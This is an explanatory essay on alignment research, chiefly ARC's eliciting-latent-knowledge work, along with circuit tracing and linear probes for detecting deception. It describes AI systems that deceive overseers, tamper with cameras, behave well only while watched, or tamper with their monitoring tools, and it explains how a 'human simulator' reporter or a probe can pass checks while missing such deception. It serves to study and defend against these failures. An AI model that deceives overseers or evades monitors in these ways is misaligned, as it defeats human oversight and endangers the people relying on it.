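# Aligning AI without relying on human understanding of it: which uses of interpretability remain

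## Where the requirement comes from and what it says

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most current work in the field concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A procedure called gradient descent sets the weights. It runs the network on examples, measures the error with a score called the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. When the finished network processes an input, it computes further numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

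A developer can inspect every weight in a neural network and still have little idea what the network has learned. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the result need not make sense to a person. Interpretability covers any method of learning about a model from its internals and not only from its behaviour, whether a person or a machine reads the result.

Some alignment researchers require that an alignment method's safety not depend on people understanding how the model reasons. The reasoning behind this requirement comes mostly from Paul Christiano, who trained as a theoretical computer scientist, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit he founded in 2021. Neither Christiano nor ARC gave the requirement a name or a canonical wording. It is inferred from several texts from 2017 to 2021 and is only as strong as their premises. It still allows researchers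 to look inside models, and Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that interpretability keeps turning up as a building block in many possible alignment plans.

### Standards for an alignment method

In February 2017 Christiano set out three properties that he wanted from an alignment method. It should be secure, competitive and scalable.

Christiano used "secure" to mean that the method should hold up in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary. Developers of ordinary software can often try it and find that it works well enough until somebody attacks it. Christiano thought this was a poor way to do alignment research. He considered it reasonable to ask that an AI system never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, even though no system performs well on every input. Researchers cannot establish this by observation alone, so they also need an argument.

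A competitive alignment method adds little to the cost of training and yields a model almost as capable as one trained without it. Developers can always avoid building dangerous AI by building something far less capable, so the interesting question is how much they have to give up. Christiano's test was that the share of resources going to alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. His reason was political. Developers who accept a handicap fall behind those who don't, and the most capable systems then come from whoever tolerates the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but it would have to work across borders, and it becomes harder the more developers have to give up for safety. Not everyone in the field gives competitiveness this much weight. In the AXRP interview, Christiano said it was probably the biggest difference between his approach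 and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

Scalable methods keep working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. The standard example of a method that doesn't scale is a hand-written reward function that only approximates what its author wants. It may work for a weak system but fail with a stronger one, which finds ways to score well that the author didn't intend.

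By the end of 2021 the list had changed. On 14 December ARC advertised for researchers in Christiano and Xu (2021), *ARC is hiring*, and a reader asked how it differed from other alignment organisations. ARC replied under the advertisement that it wanted solutions that are competitive, that work however far developers scale up machine learning, and that work in any plausible situation, without empirical assumptions about what machine learning systems end up learning. The word "secure" is no longer on the list. The condition about assumptions covers much of what that word required and is more specific, because the unknown that a method has to withstand is now what the model has learned. This matters a great deal for interpretability, because a method that works only if networks reason in ways people can follow depends on such an assumption.

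In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) focuses on what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on detailed facts about what networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with size. He would prefer a technique that works however those facts turn out. He therefore alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails, and he drops the algorithm if the story holds up under scrutiny. He guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that passes this test.

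The stories can look far-fetched because they feature networks that simulate physics or deduce theorems from axioms, and no real network is so tidy. Christiano replies that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, so one that fails on simple cognition is unlikely to succeed on complicated cognition. He adds that a bigger and messier model is more likely to contain some neurons whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to be that easy to understand in every part. A safety case that needs people to understand the whole model is therefore harder to make for a larger model.

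A more practical worry is that the standard may be needlessly high. AI systems could turn out safe enough even if nobody can prove it in advance, and researchers could spend years pursuing an impossible standard without learning that it was impossible. Christiano concedes much of this, and put the chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters at perhaps 50 per cent. He still argues for trying, because a clear account of why the standard cannot be met would itself be worth having. Someone who only wants good odds with the next generation of models can reasonably reject the standard, and then has much less reason to accept the requirement.

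### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), an ARC report, gives the fullest version of the argument from these standards to the requirement. It builds the argument around an imaginary security system.

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage should rate best. The actions may be far too intricate for anyone to follow, and people judge only how things look at the end.

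The weak point is that plans are judged by how things look. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same footage as one that lets a thief swap it for a fake or one that tampers with the camera, and nothing in the search favours the plan that keeps the diamond safe. The authors think installing more cameras is sensible as far as it goes, but sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat them all. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the vault itself.

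However, the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, so it must represent the doctoring somewhere in its internals. The owner needs that information, and the problem is to extract it.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes a reporter, a learned component that reads the predictor's internals and answers questions about what the predictor knows, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The paper has no formal definition of "know" and considers only clear cases, which must meet three conditions. The question must be about something concrete in the world, the predictor must understand well enough how people use the words, and it must correctly predict the consequences of an event that the answer says did not happen.

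If a working reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone, the owner rejects the plan without learning how the theft would have worked or anything else about the predictor's reasoning. This would meet the requirement, because the owner would be safe without understanding how the model thinks.

How would one train a reporter? The obvious way is to use easy questions. Let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and people can label each case with confidence, and hope that the reporter goes on to answer hard questions honestly. The difficulty is that two quite different reporters would get every easy question right:

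- The **direct translator** says what the predictor takes to be true.
- The **human simulator** says what a person looking at the same evidence would believe.

To make the contrast exact, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. The person's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's node to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then runs the person's inference on them. The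 two agree whenever the person would have judged correctly, so easy questions alone do not determine which one gradient descent will find. Once a plan is good enough to fool the person, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

### Why people may not be able to keep up

The report is structured as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a predictor for which the strategy would fail, and a bad reporter that would still pass the training. The builder must then show that this scenario is inconsistent or propose a new strategy. A scenario only needs to be plausible, not likely, so the report can use Bayes nets while acknowledging that real networks are much messier.

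In several rounds the builder tries to improve people's understanding, because people who understand more can label harder cases, and those cases might expose a reporter that merely imitates people.

The builder first puts a trusted operator at the controls, who tries to fool other people and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose a human could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the case wrong and is penalized in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks all hundred. It still uses only human concepts, but more thoroughly than any human would, and it does as well on the training cases as the direct translator. It fails later, against an attack that nobody could have thought of, such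 as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that human physics hasn't discovered.

So the builder tries to expand human knowledge with AI help. The paper uses "doing science" for all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and it imagines AI assistants that speed up the whole process. Researchers have proposed ways to get trustworthy assistants, including debate, in which AI systems argue about the right answer in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which a person hands parts of a hard question to AI helpers. None of these is sure to work. The paper assumes that they do, but finds that the resources required are still a problem.

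The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, while people acquire theirs through changes they can follow. There is no particular reason why the two processes should take the same effort to reach the same knowledge, and either might take less effort for any given piece of it.

The authors illustrate this with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Training a more powerful successor could well cost much less than training a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In that case, the best way to study biology might be to train large networks that predict biological systems, and people might understand nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

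On AXRP, Christiano gave some reasons to expect a gap of this kind. One is that some knowledge does not come from reasoning. Nobody can find the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into simpler ones; somebody has to go and look, and gradient descent stores many such facts in a network. Another is that much of what a network learns is more like skill than fact. An image classifier may learn that a certain kind of curve very often belongs to a book. A person can put that into words, but the description is much longer than the original and harder to search. Christiano had considered using gradient descent to write a reference manual that would let people match a network's predictions by reading it, but he concluded that plain text would not work. To replace a simulation held in a billion weights, the manual would need a billion numbers, and even then its readers could say where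 the atoms were but not where the people were.

With the standards from the previous pages in place, the argument for the requirement runs as follows.

1. Gradient descent may give a model knowledge more cheaply than people could acquire it, even with AI assistants.
2. Bringing people up to the model's level may therefore cost far more than training the model did.
3. A method that is safe only if people reach that level would then not be competitive, and some developers would go ahead without it.
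4. Developers cannot count on getting a model that is easy to understand, because the method has to work whatever the model learns.

Hence the method's safety must not depend on people understanding how the model reasons.

The breaker can also propose a reporter that defeats the strategy of fixing a budget and accepting whatever understanding it allows. This reporter makes the best inferences it can within the best human-understandable picture of the world achievable on that budget. As far as people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it does not report tampering that exploits a fact outside that picture.

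The first step is the weakest, because the comparison with AlphaFold is a thought experiment and Christiano and colleagues measure neither side of it. They call the claim plausible and say that a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn would overturn it, but they did not see how the builder would make one. A plausible failure is enough for a worst-case method, but it is much less help in predicting how large the gap will be for a particular model, or whether there will be one.

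### Ontology mismatch

The builder's next proposal, which Christiano calls imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to search for the change to people's own picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. People would then gain the predictor's knowledge using roughly as much compute as the predictor needs, which would weaken the objection based on gradient descent's efficiency.

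The breaker replies that the best picture of the world for prediction may leave out everything people care about. It may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones.

On AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a model that represents the world as atoms bouncing around, whereas people think in terms of cats, dogs and other people. It is easy to use this model to find the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but much harder to find the action that leaves the people in the room happy, because the model doesn't represent happiness. This problem is easy to miss because the model can still hold a conversation about happiness by predicting what a person would say, just as it can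 predict that a person would call a picture a cat. But a plan chosen using such predictions may only make people look happy on camera.

The atoms story cannot be literally true. In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. He thinks the problem remains, because it also arises if the model works at a somewhat lower level than people do, or in terms that are simpler and alien. The model could also work at a higher level than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-range forecasts from strange principles about memes and sociology, without ever referring to what any individual believes or wants.

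They doubt that a clean difference in physics will arise in practice, and worry far more about messy mismatches that can't be described in terms of higher or lower levels. They note that in the large language models of 2021, researchers could recognise some structures and computations but not many others. They leave open whether the unrecognised parts were familiar concepts that nobody had yet located, or were foreign and had no short explanation. They also leave open whether models would become harder to understand as their abilities overtook those of humans.

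They also raise a serious objection to their own argument: understanding a model that already exists may take far less work than discovering it. Suppose that aliens are simulating our universe, and that they give us the code, a computer able to run it, and the program that turns it into video. Human civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out those rules unaided. They suggest that people who could watch the simulation run could look for the parts that correspond to ordinary objects, and that the true correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it. This could take a few years. If people can recognise a correct translation that quickly, their judgement could define a loss for training a reporter, and the time and effort that science takes would matter less.

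*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires a description of how people would recognise the right translation for any Bayes net they might be given, not just the hope that they would recognise it easily. Nobody is expected to have time to carry out the procedure, but the description must be convincing evidence that a team of people with AI assistants could do so given enough time. Without such a description, the team is back where it started, with a model that predicts very well, a set of cases it can label, and a search for a reporter that may well return the human simulator.

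A feeling of recognition is poor protection against that outcome, because people find the human simulator's answers convincing. The report's appendix on interpretability extends the problem beyond question-answering. Where a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals, a reporter can in effect make up the structure researchers hope to find. The report favours examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, and making that examination part of the training objective. This idea leads towards ARC's later work on explanations for algorithms to use.

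## What it forbids, what it allows, and how to judge a case

The requirement forbids safety claims that depend on a person understanding the model's reasoning, but it doesn't limit what a machine may read. For example, the reporter that ARC proposes uses the predictor's internals.

### How the misreading arises

People still take the requirement as a rejection of interpretability, mostly because of what the word meant in 2021. In October of that year, the funder Open Philanthropy invited research proposals on AI alignment. Chris Olah, who did much to establish the field, wrote the part of the call on model internals, *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). His first condition is that research map a network's parameters to algorithms a person can understand. To a reader with that definition in mind, saying that safety cannot rest on human understanding sounds like dismissing the whole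 field.

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, expressed doubt about tools whose output helps only a person who already has the right concepts. She was not keen on the word "transparency" because it brought to mind tools resembling neuroscience, which did not seem to her to scale to situations where people lack the concepts a model is using. Taken alone, this remark could also be read as a reason not to look inside models. But in the same exchange she said she liked the idea of finding out what language models are thinking, especially where they know more than people do. She was unsure how to do it, and wondered whether it would look like Olah's work or like training models to answer questions about their own thinking.

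Christiano and colleagues go further and argue that a method probably has to look inside the model. Answers to the training questions cannot distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, so information beyond behaviour "seems necessary". They look for this information in the reporter's parameters and computation, and propose adding a penalty to the training loss for any structural feature that would reveal a human simulator.

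One of these penalties is on the computation needed to produce the reporter's answer. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, whereas a human simulator needs the finished predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The training procedure therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to use, and penalises it for all the computation needed to produce them. It also penalises the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could take the earliest activations and redo the predictor's work. A program adds up the computation, and gradient descent favours the reporter that requires less, without anyone reading an activation.

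The paper also gives a case where its proposal fails, even though the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the predictor. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is compromised, a person is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. It then answers early, incurs a small penalty and misses the theft.

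The easiest case in the report's appendix on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computations piece by piece, is one where a single neuron, a unit whose activation is one number, represents whether the diamond is in the room. Researchers could find it by searching through the neurons by hand or by training a reporter under a constraint that favours simple, sparse connections. Even here they might pick out a neuron that represents "a person thinks there is a diamond", though its relationships to other neurons might expose the mistake. In the hard cases several interpretations look plausible, and somebody or something has to choose among them. This involves checking whether interpretations of different parts of the model agree and judging which one is least likely to describe a concept the model doesn't have.

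Christiano and colleagues say that if researchers could write those checks down completely, they would have a plausible solution to the whole problem. They could use the checks as a loss for training a reporter, or as a "recipe for automated interpretability". If the checks stay in the heads of experienced researchers, nobody can tell whether they will carry over to a more powerful model. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard training a reporter and interpreting a network as extremely closely related. But they stress that most interpretability researchers study how current networks happen to store knowledge and hope to scale that up, instead of designing for the worst case.

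### Five steps for judging a case

Neither Christiano nor ARC has published a procedure for deciding whether a use of interpretability meets the requirement, so the steps below are reconstructed from their arguments.

1. Name the safety decision, such as releasing a model or rejecting a plan, and the claim that supports it.
2. List each point where a person acts, from choosing what to examine to making the final decision.
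3. Say what the person must understand at each point: the question, the tool's track record, or the model's reasoning. Only a need to understand the model's reasoning can break the requirement.
4. Imagine a model whose concepts no person shares, and ask whether the safety claim survives.
5. Ask how the cost grows with the model, in human effort above all.

Judging a case should begin with the decision, because the same technique can be harmless in one use and disqualifying in another. A circuit diagram in a research paper is harmless, but using the same diagram to justify releasing a model makes a safety claim depend on it.

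Even the question put to an AI system can be hard to understand. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", meaning questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. This is one reason the SmartVault questions are about a diamond and a camera. In another of their examples, overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI system knows about viruses. The system doesn't have to teach them virology, and a wrong answer about miasma would not be a clear failure, because their idea of miasma is too vague to support clear statements. Asking whether a model is lying is difficult for a similar reason. In his call, Olah lists deliberate deception among the things most worth detecting, and adds that defining it exactly would be part of the work.

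Judging a detector by its track record requires less understanding from people. Someone who doesn't know what a detector computes can still know how often it has caught faults that researchers planted. Whether past success is a good guide to the next model is a separate and serious problem, which belongs with the checking of tools.

The thought experiment about unshared concepts comes from ontology mismatch, and the question about resources comes from the standard that a method be competitive. A use can fail on either ground. For example, people might be able to understand a model but take too long for the method to be competitive.

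### A circuit traced by hand

A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights connecting them that together do one recognisable part of a network's work. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a circuit that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, found in a language model. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's representation of Dallas activates its representation of Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate Austin.

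When the requirement took shape, the most thorough example came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah and his collaborators found neurons that seemed to detect curves and worked out from the weights how they did so. They then built a replacement by setting the weights by hand. Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a response to Olah's call for proposals, describes the experiment that followed as the most exciting part of the work. Setting the original neurons' activations to zero lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3 per cent, and replacing them with the hand-made version recovered half of that loss.

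Suppose a developer releases a language model because researchers traced its circuits and found none that would lead it to deceive its users. The researchers chose which neurons to examine, looked at the inputs that activate them, guessed what they represent, followed the weights from layer to layer, and decided that the resulting explanation showed no deception. Nearly all of this requires them to understand how the model reasons. If the model used concepts that no person shares, they would have no explanation to judge, or a familiar one that was wrong. Either way the claim would lose its support, so hand tracing fails the test as the basis of a safety claim.

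The amount of work required supports the same conclusion. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah's 2021 call described it as the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered. A model with a trillion parameters is 20 million times as large. The curve neurons are rotated copies of one another, and regularities of this kind simplify some early vision circuits by as much as a factor of 50, but that leaves most of the gap. Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30 per cent of the neurons in InceptionV1, by far the best-understood network of its time.

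One answer is that people need to read only the part that matters for safety. Olah's call suggests that researchers might one day find that 0.1 per cent of a model handles all its social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would have to show up there. This would cut the labour a thousandfold. However, the safety claim would rest on the other 99.9 per cent playing no part in deception, and someone would have to establish that without reading it. The people reading the 0.1 per cent would still need to have the concepts it uses.

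Another answer, from Christiano, is to automate the work. He thought there was a very good chance of automating the literal steps a person takes to understand a network, cheaply enough for the largest models. That would remove the objection about cost. The objection that a network may use concepts people don't share would still apply to any process that ends with a person judging an explanation, but not to one that ends with a result an algorithm can check.

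Christiano also raised a more hopeful possibility for human understanding. He did not expect simple stories about individual neurons in general. Many might be messes of unfamiliar concepts, of which a person could understand one small aspect at a time, and asking what such a neuron means might make as little sense as asking what one transistor in a computer means. Even so, researchers could try to write algorithms that people fully understand and that perform as well as the network. He suspected that this depends on whether people can build arbitrarily complex structures, in ways they understand, out of parts they understand, and he did not claim to know whether they can. If they can do this without much extra effort, a safety case based on human understanding could be competitive, and the argument for the requirement would be much weaker.

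### A reporter asked about the diamond

In the SmartVault example, the decision is whether to carry out a plan, and the supporting claim is that the diamond will still be in the room afterwards. People choose the question, label the easy cases and act on the answer. To do this, they need to understand the question and have a reason to trust the reporter, such as its record on cases with known answers or an argument about how its training works. They don't need to follow the predictor's reasoning.

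Even if nobody understood the predictor's concepts, a direct translator would still give the right answer, and the owner would use it in the same way. Human effort need not grow much with the size of the predictor, because the question stays the same, but the compute required might. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that tracks 10<sup>13</sup> quantities, where a reporter might have to consult a great many of them to answer almost any question. If training the reporter therefore took far more compute than training the predictor, the method would not be competitive, but not because people had to be brought up to the model's level.

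The reporter therefore meets the requirement. It may still answer wrongly, and the test would not catch that. A human simulator would pass all five steps as easily as a direct translator, because the owner would ask it the same question and understand just as much. Tossing a coin to decide whether the diamond is safe would also meet the requirement.

A use of interpretability is compatible with the requirement when its safety claim does not depend on people following the model's reasoning. It is effective when the claim is true often enough for people to rely on it. Evidence that a use is compatible is not evidence that it is effective, or the reverse. Hand tracing might be effective on a small image classifier with familiar concepts, but it would still be incompatible as a basis for safety. The penalty meant to catch human simulators is compatible, but the robber defeats it. An objection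 such as "this detector often misses things" is about effectiveness, so replying that nobody has to understand the model does not answer it.

### What human reading is still good for

Christiano was enthusiastic about hand-traced circuits for reasons compatible with the requirement. His simplest argument for interpretability in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* is that it gives a clearer warning. If developers had a reasonably complete account of how a network works, they could see whether it was behaving well only because people were watching. He thought even a partial account could do a lot to settle disputes about how models generalise and when they become dangerous.

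A warning can depend on human understanding without breaking the requirement, provided nobody treats the absence of a warning as an all-clear. If a researcher finds a circuit that plans deception, the developer has learned something and can stop. If the researcher finds nothing, the developer knows little more than before, because any deception may use concepts the researcher does not have. Using that empty search to argue for release would base a safety claim on human understanding, which breaks the requirement just as relying on any other hand-traced circuit would.

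Warnings also have a practical limit, because a developer who detects misalignment may have no good response. Christiano was emphasising this by August 2026, when he returned to ARC as executive director. He called work on detecting misalignment important, since it could persuade developers to act or give regulators something to build on. The developer can then improve existing methods or slow down, but those methods may stop improving with more effort. He put the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. He therefore argues for working on a different approach in advance, which at ARC means explanations that only an algorithm needs to be able to use.

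In the same statement, Christiano says that he underrated human scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks building it should make up the large majority of alignment research. Researchers can learn how misalignment arises by studying models much weaker than the ones they fear. They can also discover things that nobody thought to look for. Olah's call mentions an analysis of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, in which researchers found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other sensitive attributes. One neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Most work on bias at the time focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so a test designed in advance could easily have missed this association.

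People can also use what they learn from studying networks by hand to build tools that do the same work without a person. In 2021, Christiano advised researchers not to worry much about scale. He thought the obstacle was that they almost never understood even a small piece of a network well, and that once they knew how to do that, they would probably know how to write an algorithm for it.

The curve detector experiment shows how this might work. A person has to understand the circuit to write the replacement, but anyone can measure whether the network performs as well with the replacement in place. Christiano considered a successful replacement much stronger evidence than researchers had for anything else they thought they knew about neural networks. He had reservations about this one because the sample was small, setting neurons to zero may damage a network so badly that even a crude substitute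 would recover half the loss, and curves may be among the easiest things in the network to understand. He wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original, and suggested letting researchers use any efficient function of the earlier neurons instead of copying the network's own architecture. He also thought failure would be useful, because if people could not understand a network's concepts, researchers would at least have a concrete case on which to try other methods.

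### The case for human understanding

Many interpretability researchers want more than this. Olah distinguishes between known and unknown safety problems. Developers can test for a problem they anticipate, and can hope to correct it with feedback. They can't do this for a problem nobody thought of, or for a model that behaves well until it recognises that training is over. Programmers deal with unforeseen faults in ordinary software by reading the code and reasoning about it. Olah compares a network's parameters to the low-level instructions of a compiled program, and argues that if researchers could turn them back into something readable, it would help "auditors to catch unanticipated safety problems in these models".

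Amodei also argues that people are owed an understanding of AI. He expected AI systems to be central to the economy and national security within a few years, with a great deal of autonomy, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". His essay ends by saying that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform people's lives. He also gives more ordinary reasons. The law requires lenders to be able to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use opaque models to make them. And a model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether it is deceptive, much as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is a terrorist reveals little.

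Most of this is consistent with the requirement, which doesn't claim that understanding is worthless or that people should stop seeking it. Amodei's practical goal doesn't require people to follow a model's reasoning. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, a check with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive, and Anthropic's target was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A developer could establish that sort of reliability from a track record, and might have to, given the scale he describes. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (combinations of neurons that represent a concept) in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, and his researchers were already using an AI system to label them. They had found only a small number of circuits by hand, out of what he expected to be millions.

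Olah's point about unknown problems is harder to answer, because a reporter responds only to the questions people put to it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* replies that a question can cover failures nobody has imagined. The owner can ask whether the camera is showing what is really in the room, and an honest answer exposes any kind of tampering, including kinds that rely on undiscovered physics. The paper extends this to a future in which people on camera look safe and happy. The camera might be pointing at a recording, the people might be actors, or tiny machines might be controlling their neurons. In each case the ordinary explanation of why the people look well is false, and the reporter only has to say so.

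They accept that the reporter will leave some things out. They would let it attribute Bob's answer to chance if machines in his brain make him say "seven" when Alice asks for a random number, because a person would have no better explanation for the machines to displace. But if the machines make him answer "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, saying that he remembered it from school would be plainly wrong. It is fair to worry that omissions of the first kind could add up to something dangerous, and reading the mechanism directly would be a better safeguard, if people could read it.

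In his call, Olah describes a fairly direct path to full understanding, in which researchers explain every neuron in one layer and use those explanations to verify the next. He acknowledges that the assumption that humans can understand every feature "is doing a lot of work". Later results gave some grounds for caution. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different maps, and that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might also activate on text that was vaguely awe-inspiring or had no logical connection with God. A satisfying label can thus be a poor description of what the network computes. Olah has also said that much of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026). That essay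 adds that engineers ran steam engines long before anyone understood them, and that thermodynamics came out of the effort to understand them. This history offers some comfort about using systems that nobody understands, but an AI might tamper with the tools used to monitor it, which a steam engine could not do.

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early vision circuits and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks are far more readable than the field believed. Researchers had long cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects V-shapes. In the extracts that *I Can See Everything* (2026) reproduces, he estimates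 from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained. One neuron he describes tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, a concept that no one would have listed in advance but that people recognise at once.

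Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two figures measure slightly different things, and he had modern AI tools to help him the second time. They are still a reason to think that ontology mismatch is milder in present models than Christiano and colleagues feared in 2021. Anyone who judges methods by their odds of working, rather than by the worst case, should therefore give human reading better odds than before.

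This falls well short of a safety claim based on reading. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects in the same article that people may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Knowing what each neuron usually responds to would not reveal the plan, because it would depend on the combination. Christiano recommended a stricter test for the curve detectors, in which researchers write down what a set of neurons is supposed to compute, put the written version into the network, and measure how much performance the network loses.

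## Learned probes that read one fact from a model's internals

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Probes are the simplest kind of reporter, and researchers have tested them far more than anything else that resembles ARC's proposal. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both run them on real users' traffic.

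### How a probe is built

Suppose a developer wants to detect false statements. They collect a few thousand statements, label each one true or false, and run them all through a language model whose own weights stay fixed. For each statement they record the activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers called h. A linear probe turns this list into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

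Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Adding the offset b gives a total z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns into p, a number between 0 and 1. With two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.

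This method is called logistic regression. A cruder method subtracts the average activations for the true statements from the average for the false ones and uses the difference as w. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two on a small open model. For deception, logistic regression was the better detector, but adding the difference of averages to the model's activations changed the model's behaviour more. So the direction that best detects a fact need not be the one that most affects what the model does.

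The developer also has to choose the threshold above which the probe raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a probe for cyberattack requests. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare.

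The developer must know what "false" means and which of the training statements are false, but nobody needs to know how the model works out that a statement is false. The developer never looks for a circuit or names a neuron, and w is usually thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

However, the probe may learn something that only correlates with falsehood in the training examples. Negation causes a well-known failure of this kind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) explains that "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" can produce similar activations, so a linear probe may detect the word "not" rather than lying. More varied examples can fix this mistake because anyone can label a sentence about the sky, but they can't fix mistakes about questions that nobody can label.

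### Two penalties and their counterexamples

People can label only the cases they can judge, so a probe has to learn from easy cases and then be right about hard ones. It may turn out to be a human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, rather than a direct translator, which reports what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator may fit the easy labels even better than a direct translator does. When the labels are wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes, while the direct translator's correct answers count as errors.

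One remedy is to penalise complexity during training. A direct translator sounds much simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to specify where each human concept can be found in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world. The developer could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the person's model of the world.

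The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the person, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's can keep rising. To report how many people are in a room, the translator can be fairly short if the predictor represents solid bodies, but it must be longer for molecules, and longer still for atoms and then fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than a model of a person, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues admit that this growth must end because the physical world is finitely complex, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

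Another remedy is to penalise computation time. To answer even one question, the simulator must work through everything a person would infer from the footage, whereas the translator may be able to look the answer up. A huge predictor weakens this remedy too, because the translator may have to consult a great many of its variables. But the translator could have a lasting advantage because it can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done.

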